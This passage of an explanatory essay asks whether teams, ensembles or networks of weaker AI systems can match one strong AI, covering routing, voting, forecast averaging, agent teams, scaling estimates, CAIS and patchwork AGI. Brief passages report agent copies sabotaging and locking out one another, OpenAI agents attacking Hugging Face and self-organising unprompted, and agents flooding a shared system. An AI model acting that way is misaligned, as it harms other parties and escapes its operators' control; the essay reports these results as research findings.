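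Real methods also fall far short of the ceiling. Chen trained a router on 15 models and an easier mix of tests, where perfect routing would have added about four percentage points. The router scored 90.6%, against 90.1% for the best single model, and the difference could be due to chance. Three more sophisticated routers did no better. One of them, GPT-5-mini, received a description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the best single model. Chen did not train routers for the three tests in the table, so the 15-point gap in science could be easier to exploit.

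Voting did worse. Across all 455 possible trios of those 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below it on the easier mix, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. But when the models were about equally good, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points on the hard test.

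### Averaging and shared errors

Some answers are numbers, such as a sales forecast or the probability of an election result, and a user can average them. Averaging removes random errors, which point in different directions, but keeps any error that all the forecasts share. If each forecast's error has variance *σ*² and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* forecasts has an error variance of

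*σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving *ρσ*². So *n* correlated forecasts are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, ten forecasts are equivalent to about 1.10 independent ones, and a million to about 1.11.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested whether repeated runs could make up for a model's weakness in business forecasting. They showed language models descriptions of two new projects at a time from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked which would raise more money. They used each model's picks to rank the projects, then compared that ranking with the money actually raised, using a rank correlation on which 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship.

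In one test they ran four cheaper models ten times each on 26 projects and added up the wins.

| Model | One run | Ten runs combined |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2-chat | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Grok-4-fast-non-reasoning | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The average change was about zero. A single run of GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting reached 0.69, and a single run of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.63. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that runs of the same model share most of their errors, though they did not measure the correlation. The test covered only 26 projects, so every change in the table is within the margin of error, and the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

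Mixing different models did not help much either. On a separate sample of 30 projects, the three best models together scored 0.69, less than the 0.74 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored alone. One pair of strong models reached 0.77, but that gain was not statistically significant.

### When weaker forecasters beat a stronger one

Averaging probabilities can produce a correct answer that no model chose, which voting and routing cannot do. Suppose a question has three options and B is correct. One model gives A 50%, B 45% and C 5%, and another gives A 5%, B 45% and C 50%. Both models choose wrongly, so a vote or a router would also be wrong. But B has the highest average, at 45%, compared with 27.5% each for A and C. The co-failure ceiling does not apply to averaging, although the limit from shared errors still does.

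Averaging can improve probability forecasts in a similar way. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all questions, so lower is better. Suppose it rains on Monday and stays dry on Tuesday. One forecaster gave rain a 90% chance on Monday and 60% on Tuesday, and another gave 40% and 10%. Each scores 0.185. The averages of their forecasts, 65% and 35%, score 0.12, which is better than a third forecaster who scores 0.15.

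Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, looked for this effect among 70 language models that had forecast real events. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. In each group they set aside the strongest forecaster and paired up the others, which gave 1,121 pairs across all the groups. They used half of the questions to learn how much weight to give each model in a pair and the other half to test the combined forecasts.

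In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster, and in all 16 at least one pair came within 5% of the strongest one's score. In most of the pairs that came within 5%, neither forecaster was that close alone. This is good evidence that a combination of weak models can sometimes equal a strong one.

The figure of 11 out of 16 favors the pairs, however, because it counts a group as a success if any of its pairs did well on the test questions. The largest group had 136 pairs, so some could have succeeded by luck. With learned weights, 28% of all 1,121 pairs matched or beat the strongest forecaster, but only 6% did so with a plain average. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the successes, since the success rate with learned weights was 67% in nine groups with at least 4,000 shared questions.

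The learned weights can also correct a tendency to overestimate probabilities. In one successful pair, the weights were 0.52 and 0.14, so if both models gave an event a 60% chance, the combined forecast was only about 40%. A user could apply such a correction to a single model. When Peng and colleagues recalibrated the weaker forecasters one at a time, the best of them matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 7 of the 16 groups, but equalled the best pair in only 2. Combining models therefore seems to add something beyond the correction. However, Peng and colleagues did not recalibrate the strongest forecaster, and the pairs would probably have won less often if they had.

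Pairs did particularly well on financial questions, where the strongest forecasters had Brier scores between 0.21 and 0.25, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% to everything. On political questions, the strongest forecasters scored between 0.075 and 0.111 and were harder for pairs to beat.

Correlated errors may largely explain the difference between these results and the Kickstarter ones. In one of Chen's comparisons, errors had a correlation of 0.80 between answers from the same model and 0.42 between different models of similar quality. If the same figures held for forecasts, ten runs of one model would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasts, and ten different models about 2.1. Correlation would also help explain why larger groups added so little in Peng and colleagues' test, where the number of successes went from 11 with two models to 12 with three, then back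 to 11 with four and five.

Using a weaker pair to match the strongest forecaster usually didn't save money, either. Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs whose combined price for input text was lower than the strongest forecaster's. In only 2 of the 16 groups did any of these pairs match or beat the strongest forecaster.

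## Can weak agents match a strong one by working as a team?

Agents are AI models that take a series of actions with tools. Agents on a team, unlike those working independently, can learn from each other while they are still working. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps on tasks where a program can score every result.

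They start from what independent attempts can achieve. If the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* attempts has an expected score of about

*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*)

Raising the mean raises the expected best result by the same amount, however many attempts there are. The number of attempts affects that result only through the square root of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. The approximation is somewhat too high, so the table also gives exact values.

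| Attempts | Exact expected gain over the mean | Gain by the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54*σ* | 2.15*σ* |
| 100 | 2.51*σ* | 3.03*σ* |
| 10,000 | 3.85*σ* | 4.29*σ* |

Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 adds only about 1.3*σ* in either column. Suppose a weak model averages 50 points on a task, with a standard deviation of 10. Its best of 100 attempts would score about 75, and its best of 10,000 about 89. A stronger model that averages 90 would typically beat that on its first attempt.

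Real scores often have a ceiling, which makes adding agents even less useful. On 9 of the 12 tasks that Wang and colleagues studied, the normal curve predicted a higher best score for 100 agents than any agent reached.

Teamwork can help by raising the mean result. Ten teams of ten use as many agents as 100 working alone but produce only ten results to choose from, which lowers the best result by about 1*σ* according to the table. If teams and lone agents vary equally, the average team has to beat the average lone agent by about that much before teams are worth forming.

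### Small teams and large teams

Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters. Their tasks included writing fast code for graphics chips, tracing the source of polluted groundwater, exploiting a flaw in a browser and filling the gaps in a formal mathematical proof. Agents had 12 hours for most tasks and could usually check their scores as they went. On each task, about 100 agents worked alone, and others worked in ten teams of ten. The teams had no manager or assigned roles, only a forum where members could post what they had tried and how it scored.

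When 100 agents were split into ten teams, the best team beat the best of 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. The teams scored 27% higher on average, but much of that came from the formal proof, where the best team filled 54.8% of the gaps and the best lone agent filled 19.0%. Without that task, the average advantage would be about 12%.

Communication seems to have caused much of the gain. On 8 of the 12 tasks, a single team of ten agents beat the expected best result of ten agents working alone for the same amount of time. This may be because team members reported failures as well as successes on the forum and quickly copied good solutions. In one team of nine, after one agent found a new best solution, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes.

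The same copying can hurt a large team, because the agents all end up working on variations of one idea. Wang and colleagues tested single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and scores on all four fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone.

These results come from only one or two runs of each very large team. The forum index for those teams listed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline. Ten is not always the best size either, since two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score on one task.

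*Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article from the Croatian technology site Mreža, reports a similar limit. Researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard University asked groups of agents to guess a national flag when each agent could see only part of it. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups could not collect enough evidence to agree on an answer, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guesses.

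Wang and colleagues tested teams in which one agent, the manager, assigned all the work and the others did not communicate with each other. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both the forum teams and the agents working alone, whatever the budget. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it.

### The same money spent on a stronger model

The study's most direct test of weak agents against strong ones compared teams of a small model with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model from OpenAI. A team of ten small agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the small model's teams did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks.

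On the formal proof, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one small team on average, but its scores varied little, so running it five times did not help much. Eight small teams cost the same as those five runs and reached 52.0 points, compared with 47.9 for the five runs. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed ahead on the groundwater task, where its average was higher, and on one of the graphics-chip tasks, where its scores varied more and one run did exceptionally well.

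The result depends on how the small model's use of resources is measured. Wang and colleagues counted a fixed share of the hardware it ran on. If they had instead counted tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, the small model's agents would have won six times out of eight.

The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also all worked alone, so the experiment compared weak teams with single strong agents. Strong teams might have done better still, though perhaps not by much, because teammates add little on tasks that a single agent already does well. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is stronger than the small Qwen model, teams beat single agents on only three of eight tasks.

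A team of weak agents matched a strong model at the same price about half the time here, on tasks where a program could identify the best answer.

### How much the members' ability matters

A strong model can also make a much better team member. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), two teams of 45 agents each looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents on each team shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The team running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while the team running the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 found 41. The two teams may not have used the same number of tokens, so the counts don't measure efficiency.

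It is less clear how much the teamwork contributed. Anthropic also ran independent Mythos Preview agents and told each one which part of the code to search. These agents found 21 flaws using about a quarter as many tokens as the team. Roughly half of the team's flaws were outside the areas the independent agents searched, and inside those areas both methods needed about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common. The team's main advantage may have been its freedom to choose where to look, although its members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

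Searching for flaws is an easy kind of teamwork, because an agent that misses one doesn't damage the others' work. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents a harder task, building a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. With two older models, larger teams got a much smaller share of their proposed code changes into the finished game, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided conflicts by staying out of each other's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

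Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices at the same time, which limits teamwork much as shared errors limit voting and averaging. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents shared a limited computer system but had no way to coordinate, and they flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

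In Anthropic's test of hidden information, four agents discuss two options, such as two investments, and then vote. The facts they all know favor the worse option, but facts held by individual agents should lead the group to the better one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

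The weaker groups did worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. They apparently based their decisions on what everyone already knew, as human committees often do. Even the best model did worse when the information was split among four agents. This is a good reason to let one system decide alone when it can hold all the relevant facts.

Cooperation can also break down. Anthropic told three copies of a model to each translate the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they sabotaged each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But more capable models were not always more peaceful, since the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before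 making peace.

### Why studies of teams disagree

Kim and colleagues at Google ran 180 controlled experiments for *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025). Wang and colleagues summarise the results as ranging from large gains to large losses, depending on the task. The clearest gains came when agents could split a task into parts and work on them at the same time.

Later results vary just as much. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) found no significant advantage for a team, but three other studies from autumn 2026 did find one. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested teams on puzzles and optimisation problems, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested them on rebuilding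 software, and *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) tested them on planning routes for robots.

| Study | Team | Compared with | Computing used by the team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan and colleagues | Planner, executor and critic | One agent | 1.8 times as many model calls per task | 76.9% of household tasks against 75.4%, possibly by chance |
| Park and colleagues | Five agents without roles | Best of five independent agents | Nearly twice as many tokens | Finished puzzle games 8.0% of the time against 2.2% |
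| Samway and colleagues | A lead agent with workers | One agent | 3 to 7 times the cost | Team scored higher |
| Ilin and Richtárik | Three agents and a coordinator | One agent | More in total | Team found better routes |

These teams did very different things. Dylan and colleagues had the same small model, with 7 billion parameters, play the planner, the critic and the executor, which took turns commenting on one action at a time. They allowed the team and the single agent the same number of model calls for improving their prompts, so that the team would not win just by using more computing. The planner and the critic added opinions but never changed what the executor decided to do, so the team explored no more than the single agent did.

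Park and colleagues had teams of agents play ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Each agent started with a different approach and told the others what worked. Three communicating Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents finished games as often as 13 independent ones, and five did as well as 33. The 33 independent agents used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team of five.

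In one game, no single agent finished in 64 tries, but teams of five finished in 65% of theirs. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the difference. With no successes in 64 tries, a single agent's true success rate is probably below 4.6%, and even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only about 21% of the time. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves also did far worse than the team. Communication therefore seems to have let the agents do something they could not have done with more tries or more time.

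But teams of five Sonnet 4.6 agents only ever finished 4 of the 25 games, and Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on this benchmark. On these games, using a better model helped much more than adding four teammates.

On a packing problem, however, teams of weaker agents beat a stronger one. The agents had to write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, and were scored on the average share of the rectangle that the pieces fill. The best of 20 teams of three Sonnet 4.6 agents reached 0.945 in three hours. The best of 12 solo runs by Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, reached only 0.893, with up to 72 hours per run. Some of that 0.945 was luck, since two teams of four Sonnet agents with much more time got no higher than 0.910, but that still beat the best solo Opus run.

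In the best packing run, the agents helped each other by building on one idea. One agent thought of placing each piece where it touches as many others as possible, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the description, wrote its own version and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece. A third then gave pieces extra credit for touching the walls of the rectangle.

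Park and colleagues also found cases where teams don't help. When they cut each agent's budget to a fifth, so that a team of five had no more moves in total than one ordinary agent, the team did worse than that agent. Agents need to explore for a while before they have anything worth sharing. Teams of two also failed to beat two independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where an agent often can't tell which of two unfinished solutions is better. This difficulty in judging solutions may explain some of the disagreement, because many earlier experiments asked agents to debate answers that none of them could check.

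Samway and colleagues found that weak agents can usefully assist a strong one. Their agents had to rebuild a program without seeing its code, using only the documentation and a working copy. A team of only GPT-5.6 Sol agents beat a single one, but it cost three to seven times as much, and several solo attempts for the same money might have done as well. When GPT-5.6 Sol led the team and a much cheaper model investigated how the program behaved, the team achieved 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain over a single agent for 13.9% of the extra cost.

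When the cheap agents wrote the code instead, the team scored lower and cost more than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. A strong lead can fairly easily ignore a planner's poor suggestion, but poor code becomes part of the product and weakens it.

Results like these may soon be out of date, because developers have begun to train models for teamwork. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and organised themselves into teams without being told to. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that fixed roles will give way to models that create and coordinate helpers as they need them. If so, experiments with untrained teams probably understate what teams will be able to do.

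### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in an 88-hour run. This is the most striking achievement of any agent team so far, but it is poor evidence for what weak agents can do as a team, because all 10,000 ran on a very strong model that OpenAI had not released.

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, gave most of the credit to that model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, according to Understanding AI. Brown has been the public face of OpenAI's work on agent teams, so he had little reason to play down their contribution. He also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried smaller runs because running thousands of agents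 is expensive.

Some of the ideas may also have come from outside the team. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Economists who study research teams use a parameter called λ (lambda) to describe how much extra workers speed up progress. It also appears in models of AI that improves itself. *N* workers make progress *N*^λ times as fast as one worker, so at λ = 1 doubling the workers doubles the speed, and at λ = 0 extra workers make no difference. Real teams usually fall in between, because people duplicate work and get in each other's way.

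Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI. He considers that very close to economists' estimates for human teams. Applied to the Navier–Stokes run, it gives these figures:

| λ | Pace of 10,000 agents compared with one | Time one agent would need to match their 88 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 1 year |
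| 0.6 | 250 times | 2.5 years |
| 0.7 | 630 times | 6 years |
| 1 | 10,000 times | 100 years |

At λ = 0.6, each of the 10,000 agents adds only about 2.5% of what it would achieve alone. A thousand agents would work about 63 times as fast as one, so they would need about 15 days instead of just under four. But they would use only 40% as much computing, which fits Brown's suspicion that OpenAI could have succeeded with fewer agents.

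This calculation uses a λ from a different model and assumes that one agent could eventually solve the problem, but a proof may depend on an idea that the agent would never have. λ probably also varies between tasks. In Ilin and Richtárik's larger routing problem, six agents finished their search about twice as fast as one, which gives a λ of about 0.39.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that large teams mainly save time. According to Understanding AI, the biggest improvement came with the increase from one agent to 10. Teams of 100 did much better than teams of 10 or 30 when every team had two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer.

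### Speed and ability

The futurist Ramez Naam generalises from such results in an October 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion. He argues that adding agents solves many problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable. He thinks even millions or billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

Naam's argument depends on how quickly returns diminish. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling it takes four times as many agents. If returns are logarithmic, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount, and some curves flatten even faster. He concludes that the evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse when output is measured by how hard a problem the team can solve.

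That is compatible with Ord's estimate, because λ measures speed. At λ = 0.6, a million agents would get through work about 4,000 times as fast as one. The expected-best formula measures the quality of the best result, which grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of attempts. A million independent attempts at a hard problem would produce a huge amount of work, but their best result might be only slightly better than that of the first thousand.

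Naam also points out that the best-known vision of huge agent teams already includes strong AI. Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" consists of millions of minds, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner across many fields. The same number of mediocre minds would be much less impressive.

Naam wishes there were more data and expects to revise his view as it comes in. The best evidence against the strongest version of that view comes from Park and colleagues, whose teams finished a game that single agents could not finish even with extra moves. But those teams had only five members, and a few teammates may well add ability even if thousands more would mostly add speed.

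Understanding AI replies that speed can turn into ability. This is partly because few people would run an agent for two and a half years on a problem it might never solve, whereas a four-day run is easy to justify. A fast team could also do AI research, which would make the next model smarter without making the team's own members smarter. Weak agents would then match a strong one by building it, as Bostrom thought a good enough collective might.

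How much a team of agents can speed up AI research depends on how well the work divides among them. Brown doubts that agent teams will speed it up a hundredfold any time soon, but he does not rule out a threefold speed-up. At λ = 0.6, tripling the pace would take about six times as many agents, and a hundredfold speed-up more than 2,000 times as many. The agents would also have to wait for experiments to finish, and the computing power for those experiments is limited. Naam notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

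## Could a network of specialised systems do what one general system would?

The experiments on voting and teamwork mostly used groups of general models with similar skills. A network of specialists is a more serious alternative to one strong AI, because each member can be better than any general system at its own task. If the network covered every task and passed work smoothly between its members, it could do whole jobs without any member being a strong general system.

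### Services that build other services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) described such a network in detail and called it Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In this model, AI is a growing collection of services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document. A translation service could become superhuman without having any goal beyond a good translation.

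The collection is general because one of its services develops new services. A user with an unfamiliar task would ask that service for a system that does it. Drexler therefore equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities, which a network as a whole can have even if no single member does.

CAIS matches a general system only if new services are developed very quickly, because one task without a service can hold up a whole job. If *r* new kinds of task appear each year and each takes *T* years to cover, then on average *rT* kinds of task have no service at any time. A firm that meets 50 new kinds of task a year would have about four uncovered at any time if a service took a month to build, and usually none if it took a day.

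Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research, which also consists of tasks that separate systems can automate. AI could then improve at an accelerating rate without the self-redesigning machine that Good imagined. Someone might still build a unified superintelligent agent, but probably in a world that already had superintelligent services. The agent would change society much less, because the services would already have caused most of the transformation.

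Drexler also argues that general agents "offer no compelling value", since services could do anything useful that an agent could. He doesn't think this makes the services safe, because criminals could use them and they could make dangerous agents easier to build.

### Patchwork AGI

A more recent version of the idea replaces services with agents that hire or instruct each other. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this patchwork AGI, meaning general ability that first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The agents send each task to whichever of them has the best skills or tools for it. If none can do a task alone, they split it up or work on it together.

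In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent, the orchestrator, divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The orchestrator then combines the results into a summary.

However, these agents differ mainly in their tools, and a general model that can search the web, read documents and run code could now fill all four roles. The example shows how a patchwork would work without giving a reason to need one.

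The argument for needing a network of specialised systems is mostly about cost. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less. The result would be a market of many specialised agents, with orchestrators directing work among them.

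This argument may weaken as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a task costs $1 on a general model and 10 cents on a specialist. A firm that does the task a million times a year saves $900,000 by using the specialist. If both costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed piece of AI work, the annual saving drops to about $14,000 after three years, which might not cover the cost of building and maintaining the specialist. But firms may use far more AI as it gets cheaper, which would keep the total saving large.

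Tomašev and colleagues also point out that there might be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but nobody releases a network that forms as companies connect their agents. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, in many subjects. People might be part of the network too, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the goals.

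Such a network could still improve suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator. If a project involves 20 handovers between agents and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole project succeeds only 12% of the time. If a new orchestrator raises the success rate of each handover to 99%, the project succeeds 82% of the time, although none of the specialists has improved. Standard ways for agents to communicate could have a similar effect by making them easier to connect.

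Abrupt change therefore doesn't require a single strong model. But a system that can divide up any project, choose the right specialist for each part and notice when the parts don't fit would need very broad abilities, so it might be a strong AI itself.

### The case for diversity

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that major discoveries are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from one superintelligent agent. They base this on research into how scientific communities work. A diverse group explores more ideas, and it can combine cautious members with adventurous ones. It is also slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades most doctors blamed stomach acid for ulcers, but the correct explanation, a bacterial infection, survived because a few researchers kept working on it.

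They also rely on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. It shows that, under certain conditions, a diverse group of problem solvers can be expected to outperform a group of the best individual ones. The best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, while members of a diverse group can pick up where others stop.

The proof assumes that whenever a solution isn't the best one, some available problem solver can improve it, and that everyone can tell which of two solutions is better. Language models don't reliably meet either condition. Chen's test included problems that every model missed, and much work can't be reliably checked.

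Singer and Garzino Demo accept that much of the apparent diversity in AI is superficial. Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which different parts of the network process different pieces of text, but the parts are trained together and share blind spots. A model that criticises its own work has the same problem. Different prompts help somewhat, but the deepest diversity comes from different training data and designs. Chen's measurements fit this ranking, since different models shared fewer errors than repeated runs of one model.

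They seem too optimistic in expecting AI groups to avoid the friction that disagreement causes among people, since some of the agents in Anthropic's experiments sabotaged each other's work. Their argument for using many systems instead of one also gives no reason to prefer weak systems, because a group of different strong models would have the same advantages.

### Expertise as a collection of narrow skills

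Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell objected in 2025 that a network of specialists would not really be intelligent, however many tasks it covered. In their view, intelligence means doing "more with less", so a huge collection of calculators would not be intelligent. Physicists do more with less when they use one inverse-square law to describe gravity, light and sound.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human experts wouldn't qualify either. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. In one study, surgeons' experience of keyhole operations did not predict their performance on a keyhole surgery simulator. Blindfold chess experts lose track of the pieces when the moves are random. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a large store of specific patterns, and that if people count as intelligent, so should an "archipelago" of millions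 of specialised AI modules.

This answers a question about the word "intelligence" well, but it does less to show that an archipelago could replace a general system. A radiologist who is bad at finding Waldo could still retrain as a lawyer. Some of Kilov's evidence even suggests that the archipelago has a weakness. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. A network of rigid specialists might have similar trouble whenever the rules changed.

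Kilov also describes experiments in which students had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions. Some students had first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one experiment, 3 of 15 students found the solution without a hint to use the story. In another, researchers told students to use it, and all of them found the solution. The students could apply the idea but rarely noticed that it was relevant. In a network of specialists, noticing such connections would be the orchestrator's job, and it may be harder than anything the specialists do.

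### Why general models took over specialist work

*Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for specialists. A single model uses the same parameters for every task, so it may have to compromise between tasks. In the simplest case, a model has one parameter *θ*, and its errors on two equally common tasks are (*θ* − 1)² and (*θ* + 1)². The best compromise is *θ* = 0, which gives an error of 1 on each task. With two specialists, one with *θ* = 1 and one with *θ* = −1, each would have zero error on its own task.

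But a model with two parameters could use one for each task and make no errors either, if it could tell the tasks apart. Large models have billions of parameters, and what they learn from one task often helps with another. Liao and colleagues then derive a much larger advantage for specialists, but they assume that the tasks separate cleanly, that a router nearly always picks the right specialist, and that the general model doesn't know how the tasks divide.

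Training costs also favour general models. Imagine 1,000 tasks. A separate system for each task costs $1 billion, while a general model costs $100 billion to train, plus $10 million to adapt it to each task. Separate systems are cheaper for up to 101 tasks, but for all 1,000 they cost $1 trillion, compared with $110 billion for the general model. Once the general model exists, any task worth more than $10 million is worth automating, so hundreds of tasks could become profitable to automate at once. That would be one large innovation, whereas the economist Robin Hanson expected many small ones.

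It is only partly fair to say, as critics of CAIS often do, that Drexler missed this because he wrote just before large language models took off. He argued that a service with a narrow task could have broad knowledge of the world, and gave the example of translation systems that learn from wide-ranging text. But he also thought the best way to build broad abilities was to combine focused ones. Since then, developers have mostly trained broad models first and then adapted them to particular tasks.

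### From specialists to general models in olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems, shows this change clearly. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems: AlphaProof, which wrote formal proofs, and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved geometry problems (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, according to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, and the two systems together solved four of the six.

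A year later, general reasoning models did better.

| Year | System | Problems solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 4 of 6 | Experts translated the problems into formal languages; two to three days of computing |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 5 of 6 | Ordinary language, within the contest's time limit |
| 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | 5 of 6 | Ordinary language, within the contest's time limit, no tools |
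| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 6 of 6 | Within a set time limit |

The number of problems solved rose by only one between 2024 and 2025, and the problems were different, so we can conclude little from the scores alone. The larger change was that human experts no longer had to translate the problems for specialised systems, as they had in 2024. A general model could read the question, find a proof and write it up.

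Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the 2025 result did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Google's model had more help. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) explains that Google gave it extra training in proving theorems, a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. It was still a general model, prepared for the contest much as a student would be.

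By 2026 the contest was no longer hard enough to distinguish between the best systems. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the investor Deedy Das gave that year's problems to four more models, and all four got full marks. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics. Including Huawei and Xiaohongshu, six companies had perfect scores. Some critics of CAIS expected that only two or three companies could afford the best models, but at least in this field, many have caught up.

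Specialised tools such as proof checkers are still useful to general models, and Luong and Lockhart expect future systems to combine fluent language with formal checking. Mathematics may also be unusually easy for general models to take over, because so much of it is available as text. Hospitals still rely on specialised systems to read mammograms, and weather services still rely on them to forecast hurricanes.

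### Copies in different roles

Many networks of "specialists" consist of one general model in several roles. Genewein and colleagues describe specialisation in today's groups of agents as often superficial, since developers usually create it by giving the same model different instructions. The gains then tend to come from agents working in parallel. Human organisations also benefit from real differences in skill, and it isn't yet clear whether groups of identical models can gain anything similar.

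A network of copies of one strong general model looks like Drexler's collection of services from the outside, but its ability comes from that one model. Such a network is therefore evidence for the power of strong AI.

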